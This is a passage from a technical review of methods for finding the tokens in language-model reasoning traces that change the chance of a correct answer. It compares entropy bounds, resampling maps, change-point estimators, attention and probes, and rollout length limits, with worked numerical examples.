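The last term is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the prefix and the outcome are known. It can't be negative, so I_t can't exceed the next-token entropy H_t. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove this for RLVR in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* and stress that entropy is an upper bound on a token's information about the reward, not an estimate of it. I_t equals H_t only if the prefix and the outcome together determine the token.

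Three invented positions show how loose the ceiling can be. Each has two possible next tokens, and the last column gives the average change in the chance of success when the model writes one of them.

| Probabilities of the two tokens | Success after each | Entropy (nats) | Information about success (nats) | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50%, synonyms | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
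| 50% and 50% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Entropy ranks the harmless synonyms level with the even fork and above the uneven one.

At the uneven fork, the chance of success before the token is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The likely token raises it to 0.90, while the unlikely one cuts it to 0.10. Most of the information about the outcome comes from the unlikely token. If the answer was wrong, the probability that the model took the unlikely token rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

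The divergence after the unlikely token is 1.24 nats, nearly four times the position's entropy. This is possible because entropy limits only the average divergence over tokens, so the divergence after a single token can exceed it, as He and colleagues also point out.

There is a similar ceiling in the map's own units. Averaging the 1 − p limit over the possible tokens gives

average step ≤ Σ_w p(w) · (1 − p(w))

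The right-hand side is *CreditFilter*'s fork probability. With only two possible tokens, the average step is exactly the fork probability times the distance between the two tokens' outcome distributions. At the uneven fork, the average step is 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.144.

He and colleagues tested the ceiling indirectly by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on selected tokens from its correct answers. The model needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same average score on AIME 2024 when trained on below-average-entropy tokens as when trained on above-average-entropy ones. The ceiling could explain this difference, but so could the size of the training updates, which shrinks with the same factor, 1 − p, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

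### The account for a whole text

Information adds up along a text. By the chain rule, the information that the first token carries about the outcome, plus what the second adds given the first, and so on to the end, equals the information in the complete text. Arumugam and colleagues prove this for an agent's actions and its total reward. A finished answer is either right or wrong, so the complete text removes all uncertainty about the outcome:

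Σ_t E[I_t] = H(outcome)

E is the average over texts sampled from the model. A right-or-wrong outcome has an entropy of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, and this total is divided among all the tokens of a text.

The next-token entropies also add up, but to a far larger total. The reasoning traces in Bogdan and colleagues' main experiment averaged 4,208 tokens. At an assumed mean of 0.3 nats per token, a trace of that length has about 1,260 nats of entropy, roughly 1,800 times the maximum entropy of a right-or-wrong outcome. Almost all token entropy must therefore be irrelevant to whether the answer is right.

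The assumed mean is realistic. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) measured between 0.09 and 0.56 nats per token for small models writing their own reasoning, and 0.45 for a distilled reasoning model on MATH problems. Larger models may differ, but even at 0.09 the text would have about 380 nats, more than 500 times the limit. Recording the exact answer instead of right or wrong changes little, since 1,000 equally likely answers have an entropy of only 6.9 nats.

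Connectives such as "so" and "therefore" appear to account for only part of the surplus. Papamichalis and Ruane separate the entropy of choosing among connectives and formatting tokens from the rest, and in the distilled model on MATH problems it made up 19 per cent of the total. Removing that share from the 1,260 nats would leave about 1,020.

They also found that the connective this model wrote carried 0.81 nats of information about the first content token after it, more than a whole text can carry about whether its answer is right. A token can strongly affect the next few words without affecting the outcome.

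*IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule in a training method that rewards tokens for the information they add about the answer. It estimates this information as the fall in the uncertainty of forced answers from just before a token to just after it. Such a score does not distinguish tokens that make success more likely from tokens that make it less likely. At the uneven fork, the uncertainty about success falls from 0.47 to 0.33 nats whichever token the model writes, so the token that makes success likely scores the same as the one that nearly rules it out.

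### How many large jumps a text can hold

A related calculation limits the number of jumps directly. From any prefix, the possible changes in the chance of success average out to zero, just as a rational person doesn't expect new evidence to shift a belief in a known direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show that such a person's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as their uncertainty falls. If s_t is the chance of success before token t, the same reasoning gives

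E[ Σ_t (s_{t+1} − s_t)² ] = s_0 · (1 − s_0) ≤ 0.25

A step of 0.2 uses up 0.04 of this total, so a sampled text of any length can have on average at most about six tokens that move the chance of success by 20 percentage points or more. For steps of 10 points or more, the limit is 25.

If a fifth of the tokens in a 4,208-token text have high entropy, as in Wang and colleagues' sample, the text has about 840 high-entropy tokens. Even if every step of 10 points fell on one of them, at least 97 per cent of them would have a smaller effect or none, so using high entropy alone to identify forks would produce mostly false alarms.

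### What an entropy filter can lose

Discarding low-entropy tokens is much safer, provided that the threshold is low. Between 64 and 78 per cent of the tokens in Ko and colleagues' texts were top tokens with an entropy below 0.056 nats. A search that skips them misses no step larger than about one point. A large step can be missed at such a position only if the model writes a token to which it gave a probability below 1 per cent. Ko and colleagues found six such cliffs among their 709.

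Keeping only the top fifth of tokens by entropy is riskier. A 70–30 split between two tokens falls below the threshold of 0.672 nats, although the less likely token could move the map by up to 70 points. The filter would also drop the uneven fork in the table. It might drop "anterior" in the anatomy question too, because the entropy there was only 0.41 nats if a single alternative had the other 86 per cent of the probability.

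An entropy filter can also miss the small hazards that add up in Bigelow and colleagues' survival analysis. Suppose a solution has 50 tokens, and at each one the model has a 98 per cent chance of writing the right token and otherwise makes an error from which it never recovers. The entropy is 0.10 nats at every position, far below the threshold, yet only 0.98^50, or 36 per cent, of the answers are correct. Each wrong answer fails at one identifiable token, but a filter that keeps only the top fifth of tokens by entropy would discard all of these tokens.

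A greedy base path would also hide these errors. It always takes the 98 per cent token, so the chance of success climbs from 36 to 100 per cent in steps of at most two points. No single token looks like a fork, even though the small shifts add up to 64 points. The limit on squared steps doesn't apply to this path, because it holds on average over sampled texts and the greedy text is not a random draw.

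On a sampled path, the probability of the written token usefully supplements entropy. In the 50-token example, the fatal error stands out as the only token with a probability of 2 per cent. In Ko and colleagues' texts, tokens other than the model's top choice made up only 3 to 5 per cent of all tokens but 18 to 62 per cent of the cliffs, depending on the model. This clue is missing on a greedy path, where every token is the model's top choice.

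## How entropy compares with resampling in experiments

Probability theory limits what entropy can miss, but only experiments can show how well entropy identifies forks in real text. They could measure this by precision, the share of high-entropy tokens that are forks, and recall, the share of forks that are high-entropy tokens. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has five forks, and four of them are among the 200 tokens with the highest entropy. Recall is then 80 per cent and precision is 2 per cent. If the 200 tokens were chosen at random, they would contain one fork on average, so recall would be 20 per cent and precision 0.5 per cent.

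Low precision is tolerable if a researcher can check the selected tokens with rollouts. In the example, this means resampling at 200 positions instead of 1,000. Low recall is worse, because later checks can't recover a fork that the filter has dropped. Measuring precision and recall requires a full resampling map and the entropies for the same texts. Several experiments come close, but they use a proxy for forks or for entropy, or resample only at positions already selected by entropy.

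### Do change points fall on unlikely tokens?

Bigelow and colleagues tested whether forks are simply unlikely tokens that change the direction of the text. For the tokens in GPT-3.5's greedy texts, they compared the log probability of a change point with the log probability the model had given the token. This explanation implies a negative correlation, but the correlation was slightly positive, and many of the most probable change points were at tokens the model had given a high probability.

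This is compatible with the 1 − p bound. A near-certain token can hardly move the map, but a fairly high probability can still allow a large step. In the physics question, the 9 that decided the answer had a probability of 54 per cent, which allows a step of up to 46 points. The bound also doesn't require unlikely tokens to have large effects, and most of them don't. Even exact measurements would therefore probably show only a weak negative correlation.

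Measurement errors could hide or reverse a correlation that weak. If the change-point model places a break one position too late, the comparison uses the probability of the wrong token. In the question about the actress, for example, the token after "Mia" begins the surname "Sara", to which GPT-3.5 presumably gave a probability close to 1. Some shifts also took several tokens. To suppress false breaks in flat maps, Bigelow and colleagues added random noise with a variance of 0.03 to each series before fitting the model. The typical size of this noise is 0.17, about the same as the change from moving 12 per cent of the probability from one answer to another, so it could easily blur the position of a small break.

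Sampling noise is largest where next-token entropy is lowest, because the researchers took 30 rollouts for every likely token. A position with one likely token got 30 rollouts, and a position with two got 60. When two answers are about equally probable, the standard error is about 9 percentage points at a position with one likely token and 6.5 at a position with two equally likely tokens. Chance jumps are therefore bigger at high-probability tokens, and the change-point model may classify some of them as real shifts.

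The researchers also ignored alternatives with a probability below 5 per cent. Suppose the greedy token has a probability of 40 per cent and twenty others have 3 per cent each. All twenty are ignored, so the estimated map shows no step there apart from noise, although the exact map could move by up to 60 points. The cut-off can hide steps at positions with very high entropy. When the greedy token's probability is above 95 per cent, no alternative can qualify, so a break there is almost certainly either due to noise or in the wrong place.

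This correlation is therefore weak evidence about forks, and it doesn't test entropy directly. When a token has a probability of 50 per cent, the entropy is 0.69 nats if it has one rival, but 3.0 nats if 100 equally likely rivals share the other half. The more precise maps from *Forking Fast* would be better for comparing entropy with the size of each step.

### Rollouts at the five most uncertain positions

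*Reasoning Pattern Matters* comes closer to a direct test by resampling at high-entropy tokens to find out which of them are forks. In the main task, a model reads two numbers from financial documents and decides whether they state the same fact. For example, a table and a paragraph in the mining company BHP's annual report both give 1,257,674 as the number of treasury shares in June 2024. The procedure, called rollout-based forking token detection, starts from a greedy answer:

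1. Select the five positions with the highest next-token entropy.
2. At each position, replace the original token with each of the three most likely alternatives in turn.
3. Sample ten rollouts after each alternative, at a temperature of 0.7.
4. Count the rollouts whose final answer differs from the greedy answer. If more than half differ for at least one alternative, label the position a forking token.

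The procedure takes at most 150 rollouts per text. In one answer it finds three forks. The choice between "transferred" and "financial" determines how the model interprets the first number, the choice between 2024 and 2023 determines the year of the second, and the choice between "different" and "consistent" determines the verdict. The researchers give the choice between "company" and "company's" as an example of a high-entropy position that isn't a fork.

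The example confirms that entropy produces false alarms, but it doesn't show how often. The share of the five candidates that pass the rollout test would estimate precision for the most uncertain positions. The researchers could have calculated this share because they ran the procedure on a test set of 40,000 questions, but they report which words passed most often instead. The procedure can't measure recall because it never resamples at lower-entropy positions.

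Even the precision estimate would need a correction, because the procedure compares the alternatives with a single greedy answer and doesn't sample any rollouts after the original token. It can therefore label a token as forking when the answer is just as uncertain after the original token. Suppose that 40 per cent of rollouts disagree with the greedy answer whichever token the model writes. The chance that at least one of the three alternatives gets six or more disagreements in ten rollouts is then 42 per cent. If 30 per cent disagree, the chance is 14 per cent. Sampling ten or more rollouts after the original token would give a fairer comparison.

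With that reservation, the words that passed differed between models. For a model trained on human-written reasoning before RLVR, they included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating income". For a model trained with RLVR alone, they were mostly words such as "but", "if", "because" and "possible". These resemble the connectives that had the highest average entropy in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, by Wang, Yu and colleagues. So a connective isn't necessarily a false alarm, and a model can settle its answer by writing "but". Words such as "different" and "not" are less informative because the model often uses them to state its verdict, much like the late change points in the LastLetter task.

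### High-entropy tokens and planning

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared high-entropy tokens with planning tokens rather than with outcomes. They count a token as a planning token if it belongs to a phrase that steers the reasoning, such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases automatically, they collected sequences of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They then kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions, assuming that strategic phrases, unlike calculation details, recur across problems.

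Most planning tokens were among the 30 per cent of tokens with the highest entropy, but less than 10 per cent of these high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. The second figure is low because planning tokens are rare throughout the text. If entropy were unrelated to planning, 30 per cent of planning tokens would fall in the high-entropy group. The actual share is between 50 and 100 per cent, so planning tokens are between 1.7 and 3.3 times as common among high-entropy tokens as in the text as a whole. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' test, in which choosing cuts by entropy made them about three times as likely to land on a decision.

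Neither share measures precision or recall for forks, because a phrase counts as planning based on its role in the reasoning, not on how the text ends. "Mia", "anterior" and the 7 in the factorization of 1,092 all changed the odds of an answer, but none of them belongs to a planning phrase. A planning phrase can also introduce a new approach that leads to the same answer as before. Many planning phrases also contain words that are highly predictable from the preceding words, such as "that" in "we can use the fact that". These words have low entropy even if the model could easily have generated a different phrase.

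Wang, Xu and colleagues also used planning tokens in training, giving them a fifth more credit than other tokens in successful attempts and a fifth less blame in failed ones. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 65.1 with this method and 60.0 with equal credit. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were mixed. Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 14.8 with extra credit for planning, 11.4 with equal credit, and 9.3 with a method that encourages high entropy at every token, so more randomness everywhere didn't help. None of these runs trained only on high-entropy tokens, so they don't show whether planning phrases are a better guide than entropy.

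### Exceptions for brackets and spaces

Researchers who use entropy to choose branching points have added rules to avoid some of its false alarms. *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on trees of solutions that share a beginning and split at uncertain tokens. Some high-entropy tokens only affect formatting, such as spaces, brackets and the control symbols of the typesetting language LaTeX. Branching at these tokens rarely produces a meaningful alternative, so *TreeAdv* keeps a list of tokens where it never branches, however high the entropy.

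The rule is a sensible way to save computation, but it can exclude real forks. A list that includes brackets would exclude the fork after "weekly consumption" in GPT-3.5's electricity problem. Cao and colleagues tested several parts of their method separately, but not the list, so their results don't show how much it helps or hurts.

The entropy threshold excludes many more forks. It starts at 1.4 nats, about the entropy of an even choice among four tokens, and falls to 1.0 during training. The entropy of a choice between two tokens is at most 0.69 nats, so the program skips every such choice, including the one between 2021 and 2024 in the head-of-state example. This may not matter for training, which needs only a few useful branches per problem, but the threshold would work poorly for finding forks.

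Cao and colleagues also compared entropy with a simpler rule that branches at the ends of lines and paragraphs. Accuracy rose less late in training with this rule than with entropy. Their entropy method also waits for a punctuation mark or line break, but then branches at the first token after it that is uncertain enough. The comparison therefore suggests that waiting for an uncertain token works better than branching immediately. This is better evidence for entropy than a comparison with independent sampling, but it doesn't show whether the chosen tokens are forks, because it only measures success in training.

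### When uncertain tokens cluster

High-entropy tokens also often occur close together. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found that a program that branches at the most uncertain tokens can use most of its budget in one short stretch of text. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by looking for rises in entropy. Yu and colleagues instead average entropy over each sentence and branch at the start of the sentences with the highest averages.

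The experiment compared five ways of choosing branching points, using the same amount of computation for each. The pass rate in the table is the chance that a tree contains at least one correct solution. Diversity is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the text blocks that follow the same branching point.

| Branching points | Pass rate | Diversity |
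|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 0.080 |
| Evenly spaced | 13.3% | 0.085 |
| Steps that receive the most attention | 14.7% | 0.087 |
| Tokens with the highest entropy | 12.0% | 0.107 |
| Sentences with the highest entropy | 17.3% | 0.105 |

Branching at the most uncertain tokens produced the most varied text, but it found correct solutions less often than branching at regular intervals. This fits *CreditFilter*'s distinction between fork probability and fork consequence.

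The differences in pass rate may partly be luck. All five percentages are consistent with whole numbers of successes in 150 trees. If that was the sample size, sentence entropy had 26 successes and token entropy had 18, a gap of about 1.3 standard errors. The pass rate also depends on how early the tree branches, because a branch near the beginning allows every later decision to change. Evenly spaced points always include an early one, while the most uncertain tokens may all come late.

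Resampling from the start of a sentence regenerates all of its tokens, so choosing whole sentences avoids having to identify which token matters. But averaging entropy over a sentence can hide an isolated fork. If 19 of a sentence's 20 tokens have zero entropy and the other is an even choice between two digits, the average is only 0.035 nats. A sentence with mild uncertainty about the wording throughout would rank far above it.

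### Attention as a cheap indicator

A network uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. It has many attention heads, each of which distributes attention differently. Bogdan and colleagues found that some heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and mostly on the same ones. A sentence that receives strong attention from later sentences may have shaped the reasoning that followed it.

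To test this, the researchers scored every sentence in their 20 traces by the attention it received through 64 of these heads. They compared each score with how much resampling the sentence changed the chance of particular later sentences appearing. Both measures leave out the next four sentences, to avoid capturing only the link between neighbouring sentences. The average rank correlation was 0.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30), and the correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces.

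The relation therefore seems to be real, but it's too weak to identify individual sentences reliably. Noise in the resampling estimates lowers the correlation, so the true correlation is probably higher. A sentence's position could raise or lower the correlation. A late sentence shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score, but it's also closer to the sentences that follow, which raises it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that position effects invalidate their results, although they corrected for them only minimally.

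More importantly, the correlation concerns later sentences and not the final answer, and a sentence's effects on these can differ considerably. Sentences in which the model checks its work receive a lot of attention through receiver heads but have relatively low counterfactual importance. They tend to come in the second half of a trace, where a check can prompt several more sentences even if it no longer changes the answer.

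The researchers also removed receiver heads to test whether the model needs them. With all its heads intact, the model solved 64.1 per cent of a set of MATH problems. It solved 27.7 per cent after they removed the 512 strongest receiver heads out of 1,920 heads, and 37.3 per cent after they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers. The gap was smaller when they removed 256 heads, at 48.8 per cent without the receiver heads and 52.7 per cent without the others. This suggests that receiver heads contribute more to the reasoning than other heads, but it doesn't show that the sentences they attend to are forks.

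A related method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the next-token probabilities change in each later sentence. Its results had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with the effects measured by resampling, and of 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods are unlikely to match perfectly, because only resampling includes indirect effects. Blocking attention also puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes the results harder to interpret.

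Neither method can replace entropy while the model is writing, because both need the later text. They are more useful for shortlisting sentences in a finished trace.

### Predicting the map from inside the network

A network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes internally at each token, could be a more direct indicator. Bigelow and colleagues suggested in 2024 that forks might be predictable from them without any sampling. Zur, Geiger and colleagues tried this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), a workshop paper co-written by Bigelow, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ten AQuA questions. They first made resampling maps of the model's answers, then trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution at each token. The probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer.

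The researchers measured the KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions at token positions held out of training. It averaged 0.11 for the best layer, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. They also trained a probe on the activations of another model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, as it read the same text, which gave 0.19. They conclude that the text contains much information about the outcome, and that Llama's own activations may contain information that the text doesn't.

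The result is promising, because a good prediction of o_t would give the steps of the map directly, whereas entropy can at most limit their size. But holding out token positions is an easy test if the positions on either side are in the training data. Most tokens hardly change the outcome distribution, so a probe that identifies the approximate position in a text can copy the values from nearby tokens. Gemma's activations also encode position, so comparing the models partly controls for this, but Llama is larger and may simply represent the text better. A probe also saves no computation if its training requires a resampling map of the same text, so it would have to work on new questions to replace the rollouts.

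Zur and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by adding a fixed vector to its activations. In one question, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a profit of 10 per cent, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The correct answer is a profit of 3 per cent. Steering towards this answer worked fairly often until the model wrote the token "loss", and almost never afterwards. The resampling map shifts at the same token. Across the positions in this text, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the correct answer, both on a logarithmic scale. But using steering as an indicator takes a lot of computation, since the researchers generated 1,000 texts to construct the vector and ten continuations at each position to test it.

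*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) applies linear probes to larger reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, and uses the activations from all sentences of a response to predict what the model will do later. Predicting a response's outcome is easier than finding the token that leads to it. In a text of 200 tokens with one large jump, a probe that places the jump five tokens too late would identify the wrong token, but the large errors at those five positions would barely raise its average error.

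## Whether the jumps on a map are real

Researchers check a cheap indicator such as entropy against a resampling map, but the map is itself an estimate with sampling error. Suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of success at every position of a 1,000-token text, so that no token matters, and a researcher takes 20 rollouts per position. The standard error of the difference between two neighbouring estimates is then

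SE = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20 ) ≈ 0.16

By the usual normal approximation, about 6 per cent of the steps are larger than 30 percentage points, so the map shows almost 60 jumps even though nothing changed. The exact number depends on whether a step of exactly 30 points counts as a jump, which matters because 20 rollouts can only give multiples of 5 points. On average, 81 steps qualify if it counts and 38 if it doesn't.

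The table shows how quickly this improves with more rollouts. The last column gives the step size that chance alone exceeds at about 1 in 1,000 positions.

| Rollouts per position | Standard error of a step | Largest step to expect from chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 points | 52 points |
| 30 | 13 points | 42 points |
| 64 | 9 points | 29 points |
| 200 | 5 points | 16 points |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 7 points |

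These figures assume a 50 per cent chance of success, where the noise is greatest. If the chance is 95 per cent throughout, the standard error with 20 rollouts is only 7 points.

A map involves hundreds or thousands of comparisons, so an ordinary significance test will flag some jumps that are due to chance. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) tested 200 candidate tokens for an effect on benchmark scores. At the 5 per cent level, about ten would pass even if none had any effect, so the paper treats the tokens that pass as still only candidates.

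The cliff tokens of Ko and colleagues have a milder form of the same problem. Even with their margin for sampling error, about three tokens in 1,000 would count as cliffs if the chance of success stayed at 50 per cent throughout.

Their fresh rollouts show how much luck contributed to the estimated drops. Every token they flagged had an estimated drop in success rate of at least 18 points. But when they resampled around the first cliff token in each wrong answer, the average drop was below 18 points in 10 of the 19 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of these combinations contain only a few texts. In Qwen3-4B's four wrong answers to school-level problems, success fell only from 38 to 36 per cent. Across all 242 wrong answers, the average fresh drop works out at about 23 points, so many of the drops must be real.

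Ko and colleagues also tested whether they could save computation by comparing estimates only every few tokens. With chunks of four tokens, they found just 41 per cent of the cliff tokens. They conclude that the success rate often recovers within a chunk, which hides the drop. But if real recoveries were hiding the drops, longer chunks should hide many more of them, and the researchers still found 35 per cent with chunks of 32 tokens. This pattern, too, is what one would expect if luck had pushed many of the cliffs over the threshold.

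### Pooling neighbouring positions

Real and false jumps tend to look different on a map. If one estimate happens to be too high, the map jumps up at that position and back down at the next. After a fork, the odds usually stay at their new level for a while.

Change-point models use this difference by fitting a whole stretch of positions at once. Ten positions on each side of a possible break, with 20 rollouts each, give 200 rollouts per side, which reduces the standard error of the difference from 16 points to 5. A 30-point shift is then six standard errors. However, the fit requires an assumption about the stretches between breaks, such as a constant level or a straight line, and the estimated break may be a few tokens away from the real one.

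Pooling can still produce false positives. In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues found many in texts where little changed. BEAST, the program they used, rescales each series before it looks for breaks. If the odds move by only a point or two over a whole text, rescaling makes these movements look as large as the real shifts in another text. They added random noise to every series, which masks the tiny movements.

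They also checked whether they needed 30 rollouts per alternative. They drew random subsets of 10 to 20 from the existing rollouts, reran the change-point model, and found nearly the same number of change points in each text. They conclude that the experiments could have cost half as much.

This is weaker support for small samples than it seems. A subset of 20 shares all its rollouts with the full 30, so the two maps share much of their noise. The noise that Bigelow and colleagues added may also have hidden the difference. For two evenly matched answers and one likely next token, sampling error contributes a variance of about 0.017 to the series with 30 rollouts and 0.025 with 20. The added noise has a variance of 0.03 either way, so going from 30 rollouts to 20 raises the standard deviation of the total noise by only about 9 per cent.

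Most importantly, they compared the number of change points, not their positions. Two maps could each have three change points and agree on none of them. A better measure is the Jaccard score, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) uses it to measure how consistently repeated sampling identifies the same problems as difficult for a model. The predicted score is 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. Those figures are for whole problems, but the same calculation would show whether two independent maps find the same forks.

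### What hundreds of rollouts show

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow and colleagues tested how much of the volatility in a map is noise by taking far more rollouts. They mapped the Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers described earlier and a reasoning model's answers to the same 100 questions. They resampled the reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, at every sentence instead of every token, with rollouts of up to 1,536 tokens. The two sets of maps took 1.77 billion tokens. An AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft of the paper under human direction.

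For the two questions with 1,000 rollouts per alternative, the rollouts were split into separate groups of equal size to measure how much the resulting maps differed. If the differences are pure sampling error, they should shrink with the square root of the number of rollouts, an exponent of −0.5. The measured exponent was −0.49. At 200 rollouts, maps from separate runs differed only slightly more than maps from within one run, with total variation distances of 0.0451 and 0.0442. So the underlying map is a stable property of the model and the text, and almost all the variation between maps is sampling error.

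The square root makes precision expensive, since halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Bigelow and colleagues therefore built an estimator that borrows information from neighbouring positions:

1. An algorithm called PELT divides the text into segments. It minimizes the total misfit between the answer counts and each segment's average, plus a penalty for every break. Without the penalty, it would put a break wherever the noise moved the counts.
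2. Within each segment, the estimator averages the answer counts of nearby positions. Position s counts towards the estimate at position t with weight exp(−(s − t)² / 2h²), and positions on the other side of a break don't count at all.
3. Cross-validation sets the penalty and the width h. With 20 rollouts per position, the researchers divide them into five groups of four, fit the model to 16 rollouts, and keep the settings that best predict the other four.

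If h is 3 tokens, an estimate far from any break is about as precise as one made from all the rollouts at ten or eleven positions. PELT also uses the counts for all the answers together, so it keeps information that the 2024 method loses by using a single distance.

To measure how many rollouts smoothing saves, Bigelow and colleagues compared maps made from few rollouts with the maps made from 200. The table shows how many times as many rollouts an unsmoothed map would need to be as accurate as a smoothed one.

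| Positions resampled | With 5 rollouts | With 30 rollouts | With 100 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, every token | 22.1 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama, every fourth token | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek, every sentence | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

The exact multipliers are doubtful. In the first row, 30 smoothed rollouts are as accurate as 219 ordinary ones, but 100 are only as accurate as 160. More data shouldn't make the estimate worse, and the overall error did fall steadily. The comparison probably becomes unreliable as the estimates approach the precision of the 200-rollout maps. Smoothing still greatly reduces the computation needed when there are few rollouts. Fifteen rollouts at every fourth token, a setting that reproduced several maps well, take an eighth of the computation of 30 at every token.

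But most of the savings come from stretches of text without forks. Within ten tokens of a fork, smoothing did better than the raw counts for forks that moved at least 10 per cent of the probability. It had no advantage when only forks that moved at least 15 per cent were included, and it was slightly worse for those above 20 per cent. Smoothing therefore helps little if someone only wants to locate the largest forks.

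Skipping positions also increases the error most near forks. With 30 rollouts, the error around forks rose from 0.067 when resampling at every fourth token to 0.094 at every eighth and 0.159 at every sixteenth. Wider spacing made little difference because the map had already effectively missed the fork.

The estimator's error bars are too narrow. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the reference value only 48 to 64 per cent of the time on the two questions used to develop it, so Bigelow and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals. They also found that a common software library for PELT can replace a user's measure of misfit with a default one without warning. The substitution greatly changed the number of segments in some tests, though it had little effect on the finished maps.

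### What remains of the 2024 claims

The evidence that forks exist is strong. With 200 rollouts, a step of 20 points between two evenly matched answers is four standard errors, which chance exceeds at about one position in 16,000. Chance can therefore explain few if any of the 21 questions with a step that large. The 35 questions with a step above 15 points are less certain, because 15 points is only three standard errors, which chance exceeds at about one position in 370. Some of those texts may have no fork of that size.

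The 2024 figures for how often texts contain a change point don't look greatly inflated either. GPT-3.5 answered 30 MMLU questions from the same set of 100 that Bigelow and colleagues used in 2026, and 43 per cent of its answers had a change point. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a change point in the 2024 sense can extend over several tokens.

Sampling error has little effect on the survival figures. They use a threshold of 0.6, which corresponds to a difference of about 42 percentage points when there are two answers. With 30 rollouts on each side, chance produces a difference that large about once in 1,000 comparisons. The problem with the figures is how the formula combines the hazards.

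The two small models studied in 2026 were one token away from a very different answer at only a few positions in some of their responses. Both models answered multiple-choice questions with fairly short texts, so it is an open question whether the same holds for long reasoning by larger models.

### When a jump only marks the length limit

More rollouts reduce sampling error, but they don't help if the rollouts are too short. Researchers usually limit how many tokens a rollout may add. Bulut objects that a sudden rise in success may only mark the point where the rest of the solution first fits within that limit.

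Suppose a model always solves a certain problem if it can generate enough tokens, and its solutions average about 3,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 300. If each rollout can add at most 1,024 tokens, almost every rollout from a 1,024-token prefix is cut off before it finishes, while 59 per cent of those from a 2,048-token prefix finish. A map of these two positions would suggest a breakthrough between them, although no token made the solution any more likely.

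In Bulut's main experiment, rollouts could use 1,024 tokens for reasoning and another 512 for the answer. Under those limits, Ministral-3, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters, seemed to have clear breakthroughs partway through its texts. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of those texts.

To separate a useful prefix from a sufficient limit, Bulut compares continuing a text with starting again at the same total length. If t is the length of the prefix and B the number of tokens a rollout may add,

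advantage(t) = success from the prefix with B more tokens − success from scratch with t + B tokens

The comparison is therefore between a 2,048-token prefix continued for 1,024 more tokens and fresh attempts of 3,072 tokens. If the fresh attempts do as well, the prefix helps no more than the same amount of new reasoning would.

Bulut applied this to 89 MATH problems and two models, Ministral-3 and Google's Gemma-4 E4B, giving 178 problem-model pairs. A prefix counted as having value of its own if at least three quarters of its continuations succeeded, this success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than when starting again, and fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens didn't also solve the problem. Exactly one pair met these conditions. Two others had the required advantage, but longer fresh attempts solved those problems.

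The experiment can't show that such cases are as rare as the figure of one in 178 suggests. In 84 of the pairs the model never reached the required success rate, and in 43 it had reached it by the sixteenth token, so at most 51 pairs had a later rise to explain. The test is also coarse, with only four attempts at most positions. If continuing and starting again both succeed half the time, four attempts at each will still show continuing with a success rate of at least 75 per cent and an advantage of at least 50 points about 12 per cent of the time. Bulut reduces the risk of such false positives by requiring the result to hold at the next position too, and by making eight attempts in unclear cases. The test can also easily miss a real advantage of 30 points. If 80 per cent of continuations and 50 per cent of fresh attempts succeed, four attempts at each meet both conditions only about 41 per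 cent of the time.

Advantages of that size seem common. Bulut examined 13 long prefixes from which Ministral-3 usually succeeded. Nine allowed an exact comparison, and in all nine, continuing from the prefix beat starting again, by a median of 31 points. The selection somewhat favours the prefixes, because Bulut chose them for their high success rates, which include the attempts used to choose them. With up to 8,192 tokens, fresh attempts reached the 75 per cent threshold in 11 of the 13 cases. Bulut concludes that long reasoning mostly saves tokens and rarely makes a previously unreachable solution possible.

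### What the restart control means for forks

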